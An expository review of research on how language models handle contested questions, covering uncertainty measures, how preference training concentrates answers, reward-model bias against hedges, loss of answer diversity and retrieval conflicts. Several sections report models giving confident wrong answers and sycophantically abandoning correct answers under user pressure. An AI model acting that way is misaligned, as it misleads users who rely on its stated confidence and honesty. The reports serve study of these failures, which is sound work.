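Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a misconception dominates the training text and every reply repeats it, the entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where it kept giving the same answer. Zero entropy also doesn't show that a model takes a side, because ten replies that all say the evidence is mixed have an entropy of zero too.

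### Ignorance or several valid answers

Different causes can produce the same spread of answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, because it had too little information and guessed. But a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may answer "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" half the time each. The semantic entropy of its answers is then 0.693, the highest possible value for two answers, although both are right.

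Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric if it comes from the question or the data and would remain even with more knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) counts contradictions in the training text as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. On that view, a model that has learned all 100 documents and answers "yes" 70% of the time has reproduced a real disagreement. A model that has learned almost nothing about the question could produce the same 70/30 split by guessing, with the same semantic entropy of 0.611.

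The division doesn't fit contested claims perfectly, because more knowledge can resolve some real disagreements, such as those caused by an old mistake or by not knowing where the person lives.

Uncertainty measures are much worse at finding errors when a question has several valid answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 measures on five models. They wrote 539 questions with one right answer each and matched them with 539 that had several, such as the question about the Civil War. They scored each measure by how much the accuracy of the remaining answers rose as they removed the most uncertain ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. A method that asks the model to state its confidence in words dropped from 0.611 to 0.262.

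Semantic entropy may also fail to show which questions are contested. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) used yes/no questions from fact-checking sources. Some of these questions had conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy identified the questions with conflicting evidence no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Activations from the middle of the network did somewhat better (0.60), but there were only 100 questions, so neither number is precise.

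In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish when a model doesn't know the answer from when it is choosing between valid ones. The test checks whether the model's earlier answer changes its next one. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer code, describes the steps. The researchers ask a question, add the model's answer to the prompt and ask again. They then group the answers by meaning and compute their mutual information, which measures how strongly one answer depends on the other.

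Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time. In the table, the mutual information is zero if seeing an earlier answer makes no difference and 0.22 if the model tends to repeat it:

| | Earlier answer ignored | Earlier answer often repeated |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" after an earlier "yes" | 70% | 90% |
| "Yes" after an earlier "no" | 70% | 23% |
| "Yes" overall | 70% | 70% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.611 |
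| Mutual information | 0 | 0.22 |

The method treats the dependence in the right-hand column as a sign that the model lacks information. It assumes that a model with little information about a question will use an answer in the prompt as evidence, while a model that has learned several valid answers will keep choosing among them as before.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the method assumes uncertainty from the question itself won't make a model's answers depend on earlier answers. Contested claims may break this assumption. Most documents about the minimum wage defend one position throughout, so a model that has learned them well should tend to continue a text that starts with "no" by arguing for "no". The test could then misclassify a well-learned dispute as ignorance. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the mutual information is again zero.

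*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes comparing several models. It treats variation within one model as a sign of ambiguity and disagreement between models as a sign that they lack knowledge. It reports that the two measures together predicted errors better than the first alone. But models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. If all of them learned from the 61 copies of one press release, their agreement on "yes" would add little evidence that it is true.

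### What readers can tell from the wording

All these methods need many replies, several models or access to the probabilities. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once has only the reply's wording to go by, which is a weak guide. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models two versions of 142 factual questions. One version was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and the other left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?".

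When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often have been misled.

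Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely", and most of the others were plain statements, which also count as unhedged. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. They tested no proprietary models.

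The labels also changed after the first analysis. Two raters had agreed closely on which answers were correct, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues reviewed the replies with the help of an AI model and reclassified 247 as abstentions. The new figures replace results in an earlier version of the study, which used the old labels. The researchers published every changed label so others can check the corrections.

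They also asked 100 opinion questions in complete and incomplete versions. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers to complete questions to be balanced, but only 27.0% of the answers to incomplete ones. The models therefore often presented more than one view when an opinion question was complete. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they had not planned to test it.

People can misjudge an answer even when the model's own probabilities contain useful information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see. They then compared how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers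 from wrong ones, using the same scale on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants generally overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at recognising errors. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly, and all three models are now old.

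Explanations that began with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in the answers, and those that began with "I am sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They used only the judgements in which it already matched, without running a new experiment. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

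## How human feedback concentrates the answer

Preference training can turn a modest lead for one answer into near-certainty. In the running example, the base model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If 60% of human raters then prefer "yes" to "no", the standard training objective favours a model that answers "yes" about 99.3% of the time, which is far more than the level of agreement among either the documents or the raters. Raters also tend to reward answers that sound sure, so training may remove hedges as well as alternative answers.

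### Comparisons, scores and reinforcement

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a three-step process. In the first step, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.

Second, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They adjust the scores until the differences between them predict people's choices as well as possible, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

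p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer, and r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.41 gives 60%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%.

Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a procedure raises the probability of answers with high scores. The objective is

average score − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the model before this step. It is zero when every answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The penalty makes training less likely to raise the score by moving the model away from ordinary language. The number β sets the penalty's strength, and Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same objective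 but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How 60% of raters become 99% of answers

Suppose that the model can give only two answers. Let b be the probability of "yes" before this training and q the probability afterwards. The objective is then

q r(yes) + (1 − q) r(no) − β [q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))]

Its slope is zero when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + (r(yes) − r(no))/β

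If a share p of raters prefers "yes", the Bradley-Terry formula makes the difference between the scores ln(p/(1 − p)). The odds of "yes" after training are therefore

q/(1 − q) = b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In the running example, the starting odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and the raters' odds are 60/40, or 1.5. With a β of 0.1, the formula raises 1.5 to the tenth power, which gives 57.7. Multiplying this by the starting odds gives final odds of about 135 to 1, so the model answers "yes" 99.3% of the time. With a β of 1, it would answer "yes" only 77.8% of the time.

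The next table keeps the starting probability at 70% and β at 0.1, and changes only the raters:

| Raters who prefer "yes" | Probability of "yes" after training |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9% |
| 45% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 70.0% |
| 55% | 94.6% |
| 60% | 99.3% |

The raters influence the answer far more than the 70 documents do. If just over 52% of them preferred "no", it would become the leading answer.

In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one answer. If the model starts with equal probabilities and β is 0.1, it ends up giving the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models (2025)* proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because any answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the end. That guarantee has little practical effect here, since the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million.

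GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this concentration depends more on the strength of the penalty and the size of the differences in reward than on the direction of the KL divergence, which is the order of the two models in its formula. Researchers often attribute the concentration to the direction, but with a weak penalty, either direction can make the best model one that gives nearly all its probability to a single answer. A better training algorithm would only reach that model more reliably.

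Equal rewards don't make answers equally likely, according to the authors' summary of the 2026 conference version. If raters split evenly, "yes" and "no" keep their 70/30 odds at any β. The proposed remedy raises the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In this example, "no" would need an extra reward of β ln(70/30), or about 0.08, to become as likely as "yes".

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

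Slocum and colleagues propose a different remedy. The KL penalty combines two terms: an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which keeps the new model's answers close to what the old model would have written. Ordinary preference training gives both terms the weight β, so developers can't weaken the pull of the old model without also giving up variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight, α. The odds become

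q/(1 − q) = (b/(1 − b))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the running example ends at 62% "yes", close to the raters' 60%.

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a version trained with DPO often reused the same name for the doctor. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 gave more variety but also produced many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning gave similar variety with much less damage to the text. However, quality started to fall as α rose, and the method worked best at settings that fell well short of matching the raters' proportions.

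One possible reason is that some disagreement between raters is error. In the data Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, and much of that may be random noise. If 101 independent raters each have a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, their majority is correct about 98% of the time. A model would then be justified in turning their 60/40 split into near-certainty. The argument fails if the raters share a misconception, and it doesn't apply when they disagree about values. The comparisons alone don't show which case produced the split.

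### What happens when a third answer competes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families. Most of these applicants prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

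Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. Suppose 60 raters rank "yes" first, "the evidence is mixed" second and "no" third, and the other 40 have the opposite order:

| Answer | Wins against "yes" | Wins against "mixed" | Wins against "no" | Average |
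|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Mixed" | 40% | – | 60% | 50% |
| "No" | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |

"Yes" gets the highest score, even though every rater may have found the mixed answer almost as good as their favourite. If each rater gives 1 to their favourite, 0.9 to "mixed" and 0 to the opposite answer, the averages are 0.9 for "mixed", 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". "Mixed" still loses because pairwise choices don't record how strongly anyone prefers an answer. Starting from equal probabilities with a β of 0.1, the model that best meets the training objective would say "yes" about 93% of the time and "mixed" about 6%.

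The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40 raters in the minority claimed to prefer "mixed" to "no", "mixed" would win 70% of its comparisons on average and overtake "yes".

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that a hidden factor is dividing the raters. In a test on data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, the method detected the conflict between the two aims without labels showing which aim applied to each comparison.

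### Why real training may not reach the optimum

The 99.3% figure describes the best possible model under the objective, and real training may never produce that model. The derivation assumes that there are enough comparisons to measure the raters' split exactly, that the reward model fits that split, and that the language model can represent any distribution over answers. It also treats each answer as only a verdict, whereas raters compare whole texts and may choose one for its clarity or length.

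Developers also limit the training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, list early stopping and a strong KL penalty among the usual ways to preserve variety. They show that without the penalty, an answer's score changes at each step by its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model gives one good answer 60% of the time, another good answer 30% of the time, and nonsense 10% of the time. If good answers earn 1 and nonsense earns 0, the average reward is 0.9, and the scores of the two good answers rise by 0.06 and 0.03. The more common answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

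Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, identifies another way training can sharpen a model. The model's internal representations of different texts point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one text also raises its probability in others. The model generated that token, usually because it was already likely, and the update makes it even more likely. Tomihari tested this explanation only on small models, with about three billion parameters.

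The change has the same direction in all these accounts, but the exact percentage depends on a developer's settings. Some current methods don't fit the derivation. For example, the last training stage of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, has no KL penalty and rewards answers that a program can check.

### Why hedges score badly

Raters judge an answer's wording as well as its conclusion. If they chose an unhedged version over a hedged one in 60% of comparisons, then by the same formula, a model that started out giving each version half the time would end up giving the unhedged one 98.3% of the time. Raters' mild preference for confident wording could therefore make it the model's normal style.

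In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people have this preference. They told language models to write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, then had separate groups of crowdworkers rate each text's quality, errors and assertiveness. They also checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may sound more assertive. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so the instruction changed more than the tone. In a related experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered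 the quality rating more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Reward models show a similar bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty (2025)* describes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with hedges such as "I think". The models also scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones. These results fit the plain, unhedged wording that Sadi and colleagues found in most wrong answers. *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* reports that Leng and colleagues added numerical confidence levels to otherwise identical answers, and reward models gave higher scores to the answers with higher stated confidence.

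*One Bias After Another (2026)* reports that the bias was still present in tests where researchers put an expression of uncertainty in front of some answers. All the reward models tested significantly preferred direct but incorrect answers. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The failure is that a hedge can make a reward model score a correct answer below a wrong one. When both answers are correct, it is reasonable for a reward model to score the direct one higher, since it is more useful.

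The same researchers found a direction in the reward models' internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and used it to reduce the bias. The corrected models favoured hedged answers more than before, especially on questions they were uncertain about. So learning from preferences does not inevitably produce this bias. Training models to reason at length also makes them express more uncertainty, according to a 2025 study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

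### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made its calibration much worse. The derivation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its leading answer on each of many questions and is right on 70% of them. If 60% of raters prefer the leading answer on each question, preference training raises that answer's probability to 99.3%. The leading answers don't change, so the model is still right 70% of the time, but its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about 29 points.

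Developers can correct some of this overconfidence by raising the temperature when the model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But lowering a 99.3% probability back to 70% would take a temperature of about 5.8, and Mistral-7B was already writing non-words at 1.4. Slocum and colleagues report that Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on multiple-choice tests. The GPT-4 result is old and concerns one model's token probabilities, so it can't show how well calibrated current chatbots are.

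Improving a model's probabilities would not necessarily change its wording. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that even a perfectly calibrated model misleads readers if it writes "The answer is X" every time.

### How much variety models lose

If the derivation told the whole story, most of the narrowing would happen during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for it in Olmo 3, whose developers have published the model at each stage of its training. They asked 13 versions to answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the training paths had the same three stages but different data. One produced a model that reasons before answering, called Think, and the other a model that answers directly, called Instruct. The table shows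 changes as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Path | Training on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

On both paths, training on example answers removed the most variety. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

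The training examples for Think came from just two other models, and those for Instruct came from more sources, including versions of GPT-4. All these models had already been through post-training, so some of the variety Olmo lost at the first stage may already have been missing from their outputs. Switching off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety.

Less variety can be an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. To check for this, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers on tasks where answers could be checked. 83% of the loss in variety remained on one test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on one coding test. They couldn't do this for PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, where Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Think's answers to these prompts still contradicted one another fairly often, which could reflect several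 viewpoints or inconsistency. Instruct's answers became more uniform in wording and position.

Different companies' models also converge on the same answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models on 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", giving each model every prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

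Word frequency does not explain this, because a program that picked among the models' answers in proportion to how common the words are would give the leading answer 12% of the time on average, and Parikh observed 63%. Heavily post-trained assistants from the large companies tended to give the most typical answers, and lightly trained models the least typical. In the open models that Parikh could follow through training, the largest step towards the common answer again came from training on example answers.

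The census shows only that models converge when nothing in the question favours one answer, because naming a tree involves no dispute. Wright and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to contested claims. Parikh reports that they compared 27 models with a web search and found every model less "epistemically diverse", meaning its answers covered a narrower range of claims. A reader who asks a chatbot may therefore see fewer of the competing claims than one who scans a page of search results, though some of the missing claims may be false.

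### When a model can no longer argue the other side

A model that says "yes" by default might still explain the case for "no" when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether post-training preserves this ability. Their questions each had two reasonable answers and concerned everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, using three training methods, though not every method on every model.

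When trained on example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. The researchers call this default collapse.

With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. When they failed on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained answer regardless of which side the instructions named. Most failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the assigned view, and only a small share were refusals. Extra training in identifying that answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged, so a model can keep a default answer and still recognize the alternative.

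Dierking and colleagues made their training data one-sided to isolate the effect. Commercial chatbots are trained for many aims at once, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability they have lost.

### Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied

Further training does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split 70/30 between two answers, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a model splits 99.3/0.7, it is 0.986, or 1.7 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than those of the people it should resemble, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

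The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Beforehand, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. For programming problems, the researchers measured similarity rather than exact matches. The ratios there started between 0.74 and 1.64 and also moved towards 1. A mathematical analysis and experiments with artificial languages also showed that training on limited data can leave a model too narrow or too varied.

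This result is compatible with the losses in Olmo 3. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to reproduce the answers of many different people, whereas Olmo's examples came from a few other models. Both studies trained models to match a distribution of answers, while RLHF trains them to find the answer with the highest score. Together, the results count against the idea that language models inherently give a narrow range of answers. If 70 people say "yes" and 30 say "no", a model trained to copy them should say "yes" about 70% of the time, but a model trained to get the highest score from the same 100 people should say "yes" almost every time.

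### Sycophancy

A prompt often reveals what the user thinks, and a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the highest-scoring answer changes with the user's view. A model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, even when that view is wrong, is called sycophancy.

The formula shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "yes" when the user leans towards "yes", but 40% prefer it when the user leans towards "no". With the same starting odds and a β of 0.1, the model answers "yes" 99.3% of the time to the user who leans towards "yes" and 3.9% of the time to the user who leans towards "no", so each usually sees a confident answer that matches their own opinion.

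In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) measured how much users can change a model's answer. They took 770 claims from two U.S. government assessments of climate science and asked 19 open models whether the assessments rated confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. In some prompts, the user stated a wrong level, questioned the right one, or said that leading scientists disagreed with it.

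Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time without pressure, but only 4.3% of the time when the user appealed to leading scientists, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3 fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% under the same appeal, but it fell to 14.7% when the user just asked whether it was sure. A sycophancy test that uses only one kind of pressure could therefore miss a model's main weakness.

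Evidence in the prompt helped some models, but not reliably. Adding a summary of the research raised Mistral-7B's accuracy under the appeal to authority from 4.3% to 38.1%. Accuracy reached 58.6% when the prompt also included the assessment's explanation of its confidence level. The model was still wrong on about four claims in ten, even though that explanation usually states the level outright.

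The experiment included no base models, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from preference training. Its models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. In some families, including Llama-3 and Gemma-3, adding a description of the gaps in the research made the models more likely to give in to the user, apparently even on established science.

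## What models do when their sources disagree

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software retrieves pages, ranks them and puts passages from the top-ranked ones into the prompt, and the model writes a reply based on them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can help with contested questions, because the prompt can include passages that support opposing answers and the model can report both. But a dissenting passage may never reach the prompt, or the model may leave it out of the reply.

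Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for a disagreement between retrieved passages, or between those passages and what the model learned in training.

### How often retrieved sources conflict

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions brought up conflicting passages in Google Search. The paper's question set is called QACC. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports a higher share from a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which about 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted one another.

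Such figures depend on which questions the researchers choose and what they count as a conflict. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts read the search results for 458 questions, and 65% of the questions had results that counted as conflicting. That total includes 115 questions whose sources gave different but compatible answers. Without them, the share is 40%. The researchers also picked questions likely to produce conflicts, so neither percentage describes ordinary searches.

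Cattan and colleagues' annotators traced most of the conflicts to differing opinions, research findings or publication dates, and only five to misinformation. The researchers think misinformation was rare because search engines push misleading pages down the results.

### How search and ranking remove a source

Suppose the 100 documents in the running example are web pages. If the software picked ten at random, the chance of including at least one "no" page would be about 98%. The chance would fall to 66% with three pages and 30% with one. Real search engines don't pick at random, but these figures illustrate how quickly a minority view can disappear as the list gets shorter.

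Some systems avoid conflicts by using only one passage, which seldom contradicts itself. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares its method with a common design of this kind, which ranks the retrieved passages again and writes the answer from the top one. The reader gets a well-sourced answer, but the model has no information about whether other pages disagreed.

Even a long list of search results may miss a conflict, so agreement among the top results is weak evidence that a question is settled. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a test set of 736 examples, 508 of them from web searches. The researchers added 100 by hand because searches did not reliably find some types of conflict, such as those involving outdated facts.

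Shortening the pages can also remove the context that explains a disagreement. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the short previews in Google's results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of the first car. The researchers therefore used longer extracts, dividing each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeping the one that best matched the question. But if a page describes a study in one window and criticises it in another, the extract may include only the description.

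### How the model weighs what it reads

In May 2024, Google's search engine showed people advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to a forum joke and a satirical article, which the system had repeated faithfully.

Pham Van and Tran built a test called GRACE to measure how strongly retrieved text can override what a model knows. It asks the same question with background facts that lead to the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. On questions that each model had answered correctly on its own, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time when the facts were wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Llama repeated or invented a wrong answer in about 20% of these cases and declined to answer in most of the others.

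Larger models also tend to follow the document. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer. Each prompt included a text that argued for a wrong option. On most of the question sets, the models chose that option more than half the time. The exception was a set with plainly counterfactual texts, which the models usually rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own answers most often.

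When two web pages disagree, models tend to favor the one more relevant to the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected pages that argued for opposite answers to controversial yes/no questions. They told models to use only the text provided, then recorded which paragraphs the answers agreed with. The answers agreed much more often with paragraphs that closely matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people look for when they judge a source, made little difference. The researchers balanced the convincing and unconvincing paragraphs on each side, so a model's general preference for "yes" can't explain the result.

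The models in that experiment, which included GPT-4 and an early Claude, are now old. But if the finding holds for newer ones, a cautious source may both rank lower in the search and have less influence on the answer, because it matches the question less closely. For example, a review article that says the effect of a minimum wage depends on its level is a weaker match for "Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?" than a page that says "yes".

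### Whether an expert's disagreement helps

Signs of authority do affect models in some settings. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts. Each question came with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it in a second prompt that another assistant had given the opposite answer. They included no reasons for that answer and described the assistant as either anonymous or a specialist in the field.

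Changing an answer helps only if the model changes enough of its wrong answers. Let a be its accuracy at the start, b the share of wrong answers it changes, and h the share of right answers it changes. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

and accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it changes 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it gains two and loses nine, and its accuracy falls to 83%.

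All five models became less accurate when the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did. But Gemini-2.0-Flash changed its answer less often with the specialist than with the anonymous assistant, and was 2.4 points more accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4, the specialist label led to more changes with no clear effect on accuracy.

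In another test, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same two-sentence argument. Three commercial models changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often when the argument was labeled as the specialist's. Across four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was only 2.0 points. In a separate, smaller run, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that changed its answers selectively enough to avoid losing accuracy when a specialist disagreed.

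The specialist in these experiments always contradicted the model, so the specialist was wrong whenever the model was right. A real specialist would disagree with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so deferring to one would do less damage. The losses in accuracy show that models respond to unsupported contradiction, but they can't show how much weight a model should give a published expert.

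### Scientific findings that only seem to conflict

Before a model can weigh two findings, it has to identify whether they are about the same thing. One paper may report that a drug raises the level of a protein and another that the drug lowers it, and both can be right if the doses or tissues differ. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this step separately from the reasoning that follows.

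In the puzzles, 12 laboratories have run some of the same experiments, but a copying accident reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one record is reversed. Suppose A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C. No assignment of "reversed" and "unchanged" fits all three comparisons, so the task is to find the assignment that fits the most comparisons.

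Each puzzle had 22 such comparisons and two laboratories whose status was known, which made 24 constraints. One assignment satisfied 23 of them, another satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21. The researchers gave the models either the bare constraints or scientific reports that implied the same constraints. In some versions of the reports, the second-best assignment fitted conventional biology better. The table shows how often each model found the best-supported assignment in 48 puzzles:

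| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with biology favouring the second-best assignment | 65% | 27% |
| Reports, with no such preference | 77% | 79% |
| Biology-favouring reports and a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same request, plus a note that the experiments were paired | 85% | 92% |

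Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzles, but it chose the biologically expected assignment 71% of the time when the reports favoured it. That share fell to 2% when the researchers removed the preference. Telling the model in one sentence that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised its success from 44% to 92%, even though this did not reveal which reports belonged together. The corresponding changes for GPT-5.6 Sol were too small to distinguish from chance.

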